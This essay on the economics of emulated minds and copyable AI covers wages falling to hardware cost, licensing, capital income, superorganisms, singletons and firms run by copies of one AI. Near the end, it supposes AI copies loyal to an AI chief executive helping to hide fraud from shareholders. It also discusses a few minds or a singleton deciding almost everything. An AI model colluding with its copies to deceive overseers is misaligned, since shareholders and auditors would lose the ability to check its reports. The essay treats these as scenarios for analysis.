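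Hanson argues that a lawyer might well agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That requires the copy's wages, plus interest on any savings it starts with, to cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can start without savings, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to every later copy until wages fall to her minimum. Since a copy needs no childhood or law school, the pace of copying depends mainly on how fast factories can build hardware and lenders can pay for it.

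Many ems might refuse such offers, but those who accept keep making copies, and pay across the trade falls to roughly the lowest wage that any of them will take. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing ems that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Many of the earlier lawyers then lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers in total, and copies of one person make up a large part of the trade. Where no em knows a trade yet, copies can borrow money to learn it, so wages in that trade fall later.

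To see where the copying stops, suppose that the last worker hired in a trade adds $100 an hour divided by the cube root of the number of workers, N. In a competitive market, that is also what each worker earns:

wage = 100 / N^(1/3)

With a thousand workers, the wage is $10 an hour. If running an em costs $1 an hour, making another copy is profitable, and copying continues until there are a million workers earning $1 each. If the running cost then halves, copying resumes until there are eight million workers earning 50 cents each. Total pay has quadrupled, from $1 million to $4 million an hour, though each worker earns half as much.

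The fall in individual pay is a safer prediction than the rise in total pay. If the hourly wage were $100 divided by the number of workers, total pay would be $100 an hour however many workers there were. If the wage fell faster than that, total pay would shrink as the number of workers grew.

Ems might also refuse to make copies for as little as $1 an hour, so Hanson distinguishes a limit set by values from a limit set by subsistence. If every suitable em insisted on $3 an hour, copying would stop at about 37,000 workers. But a few ems willing to accept $1 could then fill the rest of the market with equally willing copies, and investors would look for such ems as the borrowers most likely to repay a loan. Hanson therefore doesn't expect the limit set by values to last. He also doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible, because rivals would outcompete a lineage that cut productive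 spending.

### From one trade to the whole economy

An analysis of a single trade can treat the rest of the economy as fixed. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from the late 1990s, lets the whole economy change. In its model, every job done well makes the other jobs more valuable, so a computer that handles the payroll raises the value of the people who do everything else. But a computer can also replace the person in a particular job. While computers do only a few jobs, wages rise along with output per person. Once they do most of the jobs, replacement matters more, and wages fall with the price of computers.

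The link comes from investors. They will pay for a machine worker only if it earns as much as an ordinary computer would, which means that

wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the computer

The formula includes the fall in prices because a computer's owner loses money as it becomes obsolete. Suppose interest is 5 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. A $1,000 computer then has to earn about $400 a year to cover both. If it can run one worker, anyone who does the same work, human or em, also earns about $400 a year. Two years later, the same computer costs $500 and the wage is about $200.

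Hanson chose cautious values for the other quantities and found that the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent without machine intelligence. With those values, output multiplies by about two and a half every two years and the number of machine workers by nearly five, so output per worker halves. He also calculated that computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, if output per person grows rapidly and people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th.

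He allowed an exception for services that customers may want from a human, perhaps for the status. If such work kept a steady 5 per cent share of the economy, human wages would keep rising with total output, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

### The comparison with farming societies

Hanson calls this result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the food supply limits it. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explains how this worked for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. Good farmland was scarce, so each extra farmer added less food than the one before. Technology improved too slowly to offset this, and wages fell to subsistence. The process ran in reverse in England after the plague of 1348, which killed roughly a third to a half of the population. The survivors'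 wages rose, but the population recovered over more than two centuries, and by then labourers had lost most of the gain.

The same basic mechanism would apply to ems. Their numbers would grow as long as a worker earns more than it costs to run, so better technology would eventually support more workers rather than richer ones. In the example, halving the running cost led to eight times as many ems, each earning just enough to cover the new cost.

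An em population can grow much faster in response to higher wages than a farming population, which needed decades. Industrial societies became rich partly because output grew faster than population. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that if economic growth kept accelerating, ordinary human reproduction would fall further behind, and wealth per person would have to rise. With copying, population no longer has to lag behind output, because the number of ems can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

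Land also constrains an em economy less than it constrained farming societies. Farmers grew poorer as more of them shared the same fields, but an em economy can build more factories and power stations along with more ems. Barnett notes that if every input to production doubles at once, output doubles too and wages needn't fall. The falling curve in the example therefore depends on something staying scarce. In the short run, he thinks the scarce input could be physical capital, since the supply of computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. In the long run, he expects it to be land and energy.

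Finally, farmers' wages could fall only to what they needed to eat, whereas an em's wages can fall only to the rent on its hardware, and that rent can change. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes copies bidding up the price of computing until it meets their falling wages. Suppose that in the example there is only enough hardware for a thousand ems. Each can earn $10 an hour, so hardware owners can charge nearly $10 an hour for hardware that costs only $1 an hour to supply. The ems are already at subsistence, but a human who does the same work still earns $10 and can live on it. Human pay falls to $1 only as manufacturers build enough hardware for a million workers. The forecast that ems will have little left after paying for hardware therefore requires only free copying and competition, but the forecast that human wages will collapse also requires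 cheap and plentiful hardware.

If hardware does become that cheap, a human who needs $3 an hour for food and shelter can no longer live on wages. In a farming society, deaths would have reduced the number of workers and pushed wages back up, but here copies would replace every worker who died. Barnett, writing about any kind of AI that can replace people in all work, puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

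He thinks fast innovation could hold wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also rejects the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if trade with machines can benefit both sides, a human may still not earn enough to eat.

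### Who decides how many copies to make

So far, we have assumed that anyone can make another copy if it is profitable. Suppose instead that only one mind suits the trade and a single owner licenses it. If the owner charged employers $1.01 an hour, nearly a million copies would be at work, but the owner would make almost no profit. The most profitable price is $1.50, at which employers use about 296,000 copies. The owner collects 50 cents an hour on each, or about $148,000 an hour. The copies still receive the $1 that pays for their hardware, so the monopoly raises the price of em labour but not the ems' income, unless the em owns the licence to herself.

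Competition quickly reduces the margin. The table shows the case where several owners have equally good minds to copy and each decides how many copies to run, taking the others' numbers as given.

| Independent owners | Price of an hour's work | Copies at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | 296,000 |
| 2 | $1.20 | 579,000 |
| 10 | $1.03 | 903,000 |

Competition here depends on the number of owners, not the number of different people among the ems. In Hanson's example, copies of one lawyer can fill the whole trade and still compete, provided each copy can decide for herself whether to make another. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise that decision so they could charge enough to recover the cost of their training.

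Shulman sees the same problem for anyone who spends money improving ems. If the improved em copies itself without limit, wages fall to subsistence and the improver captures little of the benefit. Patents and copyright might help, but stealing would be very tempting. In the licensing example, a pirate could run a stolen copy for $1 an hour and sell its work for almost $1.50. Shulman thinks piracy would pay better than it does for any software today, because em labour would make up much more of a firm's costs. A superorganism, however, could limit its own copying without help from the courts.

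*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) suggests that copying bots could itself lead to monopoly. One successful agent can take many jobs at once, so an agent with a large lead in reputation could take over a market, much as a few companies already dominate many kinds of software. The licensing case may therefore describe bots better than the free-copying case, since a developer can keep a bot on its own computers and sell only its work. How far the price then stays above the running cost depends on how soon rivals can train an equally good bot.

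### Limits on copying

A government can produce the same result as the monopolist by taxing em labour. In the example, a tax of 50 cents an hour also gives a price of $1.50 and about 296,000 workers, but the treasury receives the $148,000. If the government instead gave 296,000 work permits to the ems, each would keep the extra 50 cents. A limit on copying therefore raises ems' incomes only if the ems hold the rights to the limited places.

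In 1994 Hanson advised politicians that, if they had to do something, they should tax copies and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out, rather than ban copying. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He thought a ban would only delay the change unless countries could enforce it together, because somebody would develop ems elsewhere or copy them in secret. Shulman adds that if an unrestricted em economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed copying could soon have far more economic and military power than one that restricted it, and other countries might drop their restrictions to keep up.

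*Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a proposal for less intrusive limits on copying. Each lineage of copies would have a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income, however many members it had, and would have to support all of them itself. Making more copies would therefore not bring a lineage more public money or political power. Another participant replied that less efficient lineages would still need protection from more efficient ones, and that assuming a power able to enforce any law assumes away most of the problem. The em forecast can therefore hold despite a good deal of local regulation, but probably not if regulation is effectively enforced everywhere.

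Ems themselves might want limits on copying. In a mailing-list exchange in July 2000, Finney objected that each em who makes a copy lowers the wages of the others, so they might not have collectively chosen the crowded, poor population that results. Hanson (2000) answered in *Re: Upload Economics* with arguments from the economics of population, and argued in a further message that a competitive market produces no net harm of this kind.

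In this example, when there are a thousand workers, one more adds almost $10 an hour of output and costs $1 to run. The extra worker also lowers everyone else's pay by a third of a cent, or about $3.33 in total, which their employers gain. Society is better off by about $9, and some redistribution of the gains would leave everyone better off, as Hanson said. If copying continues without redistribution, though, the original thousand ems' pay falls from $10 to $1, as Finney feared.

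### Whether the result holds for bots

Recent work in economics supports the link between pay and the cost of computing for bots too, once they can do nearly all kinds of work. Restrepo limits wages to the value of the computing power that a worker saves, and this limit applies whether or not the machine copies a human brain. He cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. Even at the higher estimate for a brain, eight billion brains would perform only about 10^28, so human work would be a negligible part of the total.

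Two other papers find the same link for part of the workforce. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the pay of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI during the transition, while other workers' pay is determined differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that pay for tasks whose results can be measured will fall towards the cost of computing, while pay for other tasks will rise with the productivity of the economy. The higher pay for those tasks lasts only until somebody finds a way to measure their results.

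Partial automation can have quite different effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is then 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, but pay in all other occupations, such as construction, is 34 per cent higher. Electricians gain because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In an em society their gain would not last long, since a copied electrician with a good enough robot body could do the same work.

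Economists have argued more about labour's share of total income than about wages. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, holds that the share can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit. He doubts that capital will grow that way, partly because fast progress makes last year's hardware obsolete and so raises the return investors need. Hanson's wage formula includes the same loss from obsolescence.

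The em forecast doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. In the example, total output, found by adding up what each worker contributes, is $15,000 an hour with a thousand workers and $1.5 million with a million. Workers receive two thirds of it in both cases, although the wage falls from $10 to $1. Labour's share can also fall while wages rise, as Autor and Kausik found for the United States. *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026) reports that American employees' share of national income fell from 58 per cent in 1980 to 51.4 per cent, but that decline is weak evidence for or against subsistence wages.

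Human wages might hold up best where customers want a human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild taste for human performers could keep labour's share of income high, because the number of people stays limited while machines multiply and people tire of what machines make. But it concludes that this probably won't happen, because other things will stay scarce too, and an evening at a concert takes time that people could spend on much better machine-made entertainment. If audiences also accepted an emulated singer as human, her copies could perform in every concert hall, and singers' pay would fall as lawyers' pay did.

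The em result holds for bots as a forecast of what work will cost, provided that bots can do nearly all of it and several owners compete. It is a poor guide to how the bots would live, because an em that earns $1 an hour spends it to stay in existence, while a bot's earnings go to its owner, who can run more copies regardless of the wage the bot would accept.

### Living on capital

In the example, workers receive two-thirds of output, and the owners of land, buildings and other inputs receive the rest. The owners' total income rises from $5,000 an hour to $500,000 as the number of workers grows from a thousand to a million. Suppose the original thousand workers are human and own all these inputs in equal shares. Each one's income then rises from $15 an hour ($10 in wages and $5 from property) to $501 ($1 in wages and $500 from property). If they own nothing, each one's income falls from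 $10 an hour to $1.

This is why Hanson thought in 1994 that most people could stop working and still grow richer, provided that they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and that the ems repaid their loans. He suggested that people prepare by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares in investment funds. Bostrom instead imagined most humans as poor "idle rentiers" living on savings or state payments. *Superintelligence 18* calls this unlikely if people start with some capital, keep it safe from theft and trickery, and don't have too many children.

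People could grow much richer while owning a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose total wealth grows by 45 per cent a year, and a family earns that return but spends enough that its own wealth grows by only 35 per cent. After ten years the family is twenty times as rich, but its share of total wealth has roughly halved.

Families with no capital gain nothing from returns on it, however high. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent hold no stocks. Much of what poorer households do own is housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. The fastest-growing companies may also stay private, so that only large investors can buy their shares. Private firms already hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up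 from 8 per cent in 2000. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that work has so far spread income widely because nobody can accumulate brains the way they can accumulate capital. It adds that ownership of AI services is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Ems would let anyone who owned enough hardware and the right to copy a mind accumulate brains.

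Ems could retire on very little money. In an example from Slate Star Codex, running an em at full speed costs $100 a year, and the em has saved only $10. Invested at 1 per cent, the $10 yields 10 cents a year, enough to run the em indefinitely at a thousandth of full speed. At that speed, it would experience about a week every twenty years. A thousand copies with $10 each could also pool their savings and have all but one permanently shut down, leaving the survivor with $10,000 and enough interest to run at full speed.

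With a higher return, the em could run much faster. At 100 per cent a year, the original $10 would pay for a tenth of full speed. The greater danger to a slow em is that the world changes around it. If the company that runs its hardware has even a 1 per cent chance of failing each calendar year, the em will almost certainly not get through a single year of its own experience. A human with $10 in savings can't slow down to make the money last, because a body needs food at the same rate however little its owner can afford.

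## How large a group of copies can act as one

A thousand copies can pool their savings to keep one of them running at full speed only if the other 999 agree to shut down. Forecasters disagree about how readily copies of one person would make such sacrifices and how large a group those sacrifices could hold together.

*Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) explains that membership of a copy clan depends only on descent from one particular human, so copies who are suing each other still belong to the same clan. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could be much smaller than a clan. For example, fifty copies of the surgeon might accept deletion for one another while thousands of her other copies refused.

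In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces. Its inhabitants can have conflicting aims, so it could govern ems who would never sacrifice anything for one another.

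### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

Shulman first considers how restarting saved ems could raise output. An employer who does this, like the surgeon's employer, can choose the state in which the ems worked best. Because people's performance varies so much with tiredness, boredom and distraction, Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the employer can save the em again once it has learned the background, then have copies of that version do the separate parts.

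Deletion also allows experiments that nobody could run on people. A superorganism could teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best performers as templates for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, which would damage most copies but might improve a few. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape these experiments.

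The same methods could produce ems with trusted motives. Every copy of a saved em begins with the same loyalties, so testers can put some copies through staged situations, inspect their software, and apply what they learn to the others. Because experience might later change a copy's values, members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies.

Shulman argues that some people already hold views that would let them accept these terms. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. But as Shulman notes, the survey asked about a copy that replaces the person. An em would often have to end for the sake of a sibling copied from the same original, which is harder to regard as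 survival. Other ems might accept deletion out of duty, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

He also argues that even a selfish em has a reason to strengthen loyalty between its copies before making them. If A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to care equally about each other.

Competition would then spread these dispositions. Suppose that wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, $1 an hour, and that members of a superorganism do 10 per cent more work than other ems, roughly what an employer gains by replacing rest breaks with instant restarts. The superorganism keeps copying its members until they earn $1 an hour. An ordinary em then earns about 91 cents an hour and can't pay for its hardware.

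Shulman extends the argument to war. In his scenario, two powers have weapons so destructive that whoever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. If the attackers are self-concerned individuals, each faces a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, he writes, the loss would be no worse than the everyday deletion and replacement of its members, since it could soon make new ones. Regrowing from a tenth of its original population would take 3.3 doublings, or about seven weeks if the population doubles every two weeks. This assumes that enough factories and power stations survive to sustain that rate. Shulman expects the spoils of war to help pay for new hardware, but if the enemy is completely destroyed, there might be little to take except land and raw materials.

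Superorganisms could also make treaties that distrustful governments can't make today. In Shulman's scheme, each side contributes copies to joint inspection teams, which run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every inspector can raise the alarm independently, and the teams can send only short, public messages. The program regularly returns the inspectors to their saved states, so they can't carry military secrets home. A country could then admit foreign inspectors almost anywhere. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could combine this way into a singleton, which could end the competitive pressure to make risky changes to minds. The same inspections could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

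### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that both nature and human organisations show the limits of shared values. Values agree more within one brain than across a family or a species, and more within a team or firm than across a nation. He thought Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that a superorganism could install everywhere with almost no effort. He replied that values in large minds may be hard to separate from everything else, and that parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values. Shared aims also do not guarantee coordination, since two rescue teams that both want to save everyone can still search the same building.

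This pattern is weaker evidence about ems than about people, because the members of a nation grew up separately, whereas copies start out identical and an employer can return them to that state. Only the divergence that comes from experience after copying should carry over to ems.

Hanson's objection to the resets themselves is more serious. If a superorganism allows only brief copies of one central em, it loses whatever they learn. If it lets copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine their adaptations in one mind. The em that performs best on average across the tasks may be much worse at each one than an em specialized for it.

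If practice at a job makes a copy 30 per cent better at it, resetting every copy to a common state would lose more than the 10 per cent that restarts gain. A superorganism could instead keep a separate saved version for each job, which Shulman's procedure for longer tasks seems to allow. Testers would have to check the loyalty of each version only once, however many copies ran from it, so the variety of its work would limit a superorganism much more than the number of its members would. Any flaw the testers missed would be present in every copy of that version.

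Hanson also argued that property, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains that Shulman attributes to loyalty. Farmers long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and this did not require devotion to a superorganism. An em could agree, before making a copy, that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. Em society would need property rights anyway to stop one clan from stealing or enslaving another's members, and he thought applying them within a clan would add little expense.

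He conceded that the workers in one occupation might all be copies of the same intensely trained em, which could help them coordinate somewhat better. He thought Shulman had shown at most that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, which is far from showing that one would cover the world.

Hanson probably has the stronger argument for ordinary business. An employer who wants short-lived workers needs copies that will keep to a contract, or a court that will enforce it. Neither requires a clan of millions with the same aims. His reply is weaker for war, because no court has the power to enforce a contract between the two sides.

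Shulman's treaties are meant to join superorganisms whose aims differ, so Hanson's doubts about sharing values also don't rule them out. But the treaties require every major power to have a government staffed by a loyal lineage and to trust that nobody can alter the program that runs the inspectors. Shulman describes how such an arrangement might work but doesn't show that it is likely.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend has been uneven. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up into separate states. Bostrom also mentions that better cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form, while better surveillance could make others easier.

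### Insects, cells and Hamilton's rule

In a seminar that year, Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compared groups of self-sacrificing software to social insects and to the cells of a body. Biologists explain sacrifice in both cases with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection favours a gene for helping a relative when

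r × B > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of the gene. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so if the helper gives up two offspring, the sibling must gain more than four. For identical twins, who have a relatedness of one, any gain above two is enough.

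The rule can be applied to ems by counting copies instead of offspring. If an em's deletion frees hardware for a replacement that earns 10 per cent more, and so can pay for 10 per cent more copies, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 1.1. With a relatedness of one, selection favours accepting deletion. With a relatedness of one half, as between siblings, relatedness times benefit is only 0.55, and selection favours refusing. Small gains in efficiency can therefore justify sacrifice between copies even when they would not justify it between siblings.

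But insect societies can grow large without high relatedness. A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or more males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. Workers can lay eggs, but other workers eat nearly all of them, and this policing is part of what holds the colony together. In 2002 Tatiana Giraud and her colleagues described a supercolony of Argentine ants that stretches about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe. Ants from distant nests treat each other as nestmates although they are hardly related. They live in peace but don't all work to one plan, so peace may extend much further than joint action can.

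The body is a better analogy for Shulman's purposes. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, nearly all descended from one fertilised egg, and many of them die when signalled to. Starting each new body from a single cell also removes most of the differences that built up among the parent's cells, much as a return to a saved state would for ems. Cancer begins when a cell acquires mutations that make it multiply in ways that harm the body. Elephants have many more cells than people, yet they don't seem to get cancer more often. One likely reason is that they have about twenty copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while humans have one. Bodies can thus grow very large if their defences against cancer also become stronger. Unlike cells, however, ems have plans and can argue about what the group should do next.

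Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread over generations, not what an individual wants. Identical twins have the same genes but separate careers, spouses and bank accounts, and some of them quarrel. Two copies of an em have even more in common because they also share memories, but this can produce conflict. If the original loved her husband and her house, both copies love the same man and want the same house. Each copy also wants its own survival in particular. A reader who commented on Hanson's post made a similar point, that ems who all believed the individual comes first would have identical values but wouldn't form a superorganism.

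The rule does suggest that selection would favour ems willing to be deleted for the sake of their copies, if the copies inherited that willingness. The first ems would have human motives, which evolved in families where a relatedness of one was very rare. More willing ems might come to outnumber the rest, but only if the people scanned already varied in that willingness, or if employers learned to instil it. Employers would also decide which ems to copy, so selection might favour obedience to the employer more than loyalty to the clan.

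### Clans, firms and the limits of information

Industrial societies have often weakened close-knit groups of relatives, giving up some of their cooperation in exchange for flexibility. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that strong family clans served farmers well but kept people from moving to new cities, changing jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. He expects em firms to be similarly wary of copy clans, whose members would have even stronger reasons to favour each other over better-qualified outsiders.

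This fits his forecast that clans will borrow and bear legal liability as units, if a clan acts as its members' family and insurer while they work for many firms. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, reports that most of an em's companions would be copies from its own clan or from other long-established clans. An em would then know members of other clans, so it would have less need to favour its own, though it might still do so out of loyalty.

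Some limits on human organisations come from human minds. A manager can follow the work of perhaps ten people, so a firm of a million needs about six layers of management. If a manager em ran ten times as fast as its subordinates and could follow a hundred of them, three layers would be enough. If each layer passed on 90 per cent of what mattered, 73 per cent would reach the top through three layers, compared with 53 per cent through six. Copies of one mind might do better still, because a manager would know how its subordinates think.

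Other limits come from where the information is. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't easily put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how much of this would remain true if AI could record such knowledge and process far more of it. In their model, a firm has N local units, and headquarters can process information about K of them. Central ownership is certain to produce more than local ownership if

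λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of the unmultiplied value that the manager could produce without headquarters. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 25 cafés, λ has to be at least 4.8 before central ownership is sure to be the better arrangement. If it can keep track of all 100, 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers.

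Local ownership is useful in the model because managers put in more effort when they would keep something after falling out with headquarters. A manager who was a loyal copy of the chief executive wouldn't need that incentive, so Shulman's superorganisms, if they existed, would strengthen the prediction of larger firms.

Yet even a wholly automated economy would have reasons to leave some decisions to the people or machines on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that messages take time to travel and that nobody can write a contract for every contingency. Light takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience this as more than two minutes, which is tolerable for sending orders but too slow for conversation. At a million times human speed, it would feel like a day and a half. A group of very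 fast ems could therefore act as one mind within a building, but a group spread across the world would have to leave more decisions to its local members, much as empires did when orders went by ship.

Whoever delegates a task also needs to know about the delegate. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind* argues that AI agents move Hayek's knowledge problem into the relationship between an agent and whoever it acts for, without solving it. Between copies, this problem would be smallest just after copying and would grow as each saw things the other had not.

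### Merging minds

If copies could combine what they had learned, a superorganism would no longer have to choose between uniformity and specialisation. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider how two minds might join. When surgeons cut the connections between a patient's brain hemispheres, each half seems to have its own attention and knowledge, so connecting two brains might combine theirs. Sotala and Valpola also consider linking people through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain. The implants they describe had at most about a hundred electrodes, whereas the main bundle between the hemispheres has 200 to 250 million fibres. Emulated brains would not face this limit, because a programmer could connect a neuron in one to a neuron in another as easily as two neurons in the same brain.

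Making the connection useful would be harder. Each brain area has to learn what signals from another area mean, and Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to take months or years to integrate with an exocortex. Two ems that needed a subjective year to integrate would finish in about nine hours if they ran at a thousand times human speed, so the time matters less than whether the merged mind would be sane.

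Merging minds could bring large gains. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection that neither would have known to ask about. Merging could also reduce free-riding, in which members of a group leave the work to others, because the merged minds would share aims and know what the others were doing. Sotala and Valpola expect selection to favour minds that don't mind losing their separate identity. If the best worker in a trade were only 0.1 per cent better than the next best and didn't object to being copied, employers might copy that worker millions of times and ignore the other.

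They also describe what could go wrong. Two minds that both want communism might discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might build a flawed mind and send it to join a group. Members would also have to give up their own secrets and any that others had entrusted to them. These dangers increase with every new member, so a merged mind would have reason to admit close copies and keep strangers out, even though close copies would add the least new knowledge.

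Merging is also much easier to imagine for bots than for ems. Developers can already average the parameters of several models trained from the same starting point, and the merged model sometimes performs better than any of the originals. Nobody has a comparable method for human memories, and if ems remain hard to redesign, as Hanson assumes, nobody will have one for some time.

### Firms staffed by copies of one AI

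Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies copying and merging to bots. He asks what Google would be like if AI could do everything its staff do. The firm could run a million copies of its best engineers, and copy whole teams that had worked well together. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would replace 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned and send out new ones. Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this role, because one good decision could be worth billions.

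Patel expects firms to grow much larger, though he was only 25 per cent sure that they would work roughly as he describes. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who explained firms as a way to avoid the costs of using the market, such as finding suppliers and negotiating with them. If copies cooperate almost without friction, a firm can do more of its work internally. Successful firms could also reproduce. A human company can't copy its culture because it can't copy its people, but a company of bots could start a hundred others with the same staff.

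Coase's theory doesn't guarantee this result, since AI could also make markets cheaper to use. Suppose a firm does a task itself because organising it costs $10 in-house and $12 through a supplier. If AI lowers these costs to $2 and $1, the firm should start buying. Firms grow only if copying reduces the cost of management by more than AI agents reduce the cost of finding, bargaining with and checking suppliers.

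Computing power is another constraint. Ten copies sharing a fixed amount of it each get a tenth, and use some of that to tell each other what they have found. They may finish sooner than one copy would, but they do less useful work in total. Patel also expects many copies to be specialists, which again raises Hanson's question of how to combine what they learn. Patel suggests that they could exchange internal representations directly and avoid misunderstandings almost entirely. But in a note to the essay, he says that forcing them to communicate in a limited set of symbols might be useful, because compressing an idea helps turn it into insight.

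Identical managers would also make identical mistakes, so a firm of copies would lose the protection of independent judgements. For a related reason, Patel doubts that one firm would take over the economy. A very large firm can lose touch with what customers want, and it needs profits and losses to correct its mistakes. Bostrom has the same worry about singletons. If one country adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, but a singleton that did so would have no rivals to overtake it.

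Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Ten is a fair count of the sets of values involved, provided that the copies' values don't drift. But the copies of each AI could act as one group only if copies with the same values also coordinated well. Hanson disputes that they would, and experiments on AI agents can partly test it.

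Patel also claims that a firm of copies would have no conflict between what its workers want and what is good for the firm. That follows only if the original wanted what was good for the firm, since every copy would share the original's aims. He expects a worse conflict between the AI chief executive, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

Human employees sometimes protect shareholders in this situation. WorldCom's accounting fraud came out in 2002 because the company's internal auditors kept investigating after executives discouraged them. If the auditors had been loyal copies of the chief executive, they would probably have helped to hide it. To guard against this, shareholders in a firm of copies could borrow an idea from Shulman's treaties and have bots of a different lineage audit the books.

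## Which minds are copied, and whether they remain human and free

Whether copies would hide a fraud or expose it depends partly on what sort of person was copied and what has happened to the copies since. In his first review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan set out the inference behind many of its forecasts: people typically do X in situation Y, so ems, as copies of people, will typically do the same. The inference can go wrong if employers copy very unusual people, if owners keep the copies in conditions that few workers now live under, or if engineers change the copies until they no longer think as people do.

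### Who gets copied

Hanson already adjusts for selection. He thinks ems will be about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects them to be calm, conscientious, outgoing and early risers, because productive people tend to be. Caplan thinks this adjustment is far too small. He asked why employers wouldn't copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. He assumed they would when he estimated that at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. In another post, he called it silly to discuss the love lives and religion of ems, since ems chosen this way would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI.

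Selecting people for one trait shifts the group's average on another trait only to the extent that the two are correlated. Suppose employers copy the 1,000 most productive of eight billion people, and productivity follows a bell curve. Those chosen will average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, whereas about two thirds of all people lie within one standard deviation of it. If another trait has a correlation of r with productivity, the chosen thousand will average r × 5.3 standard deviations above the mean on that trait.

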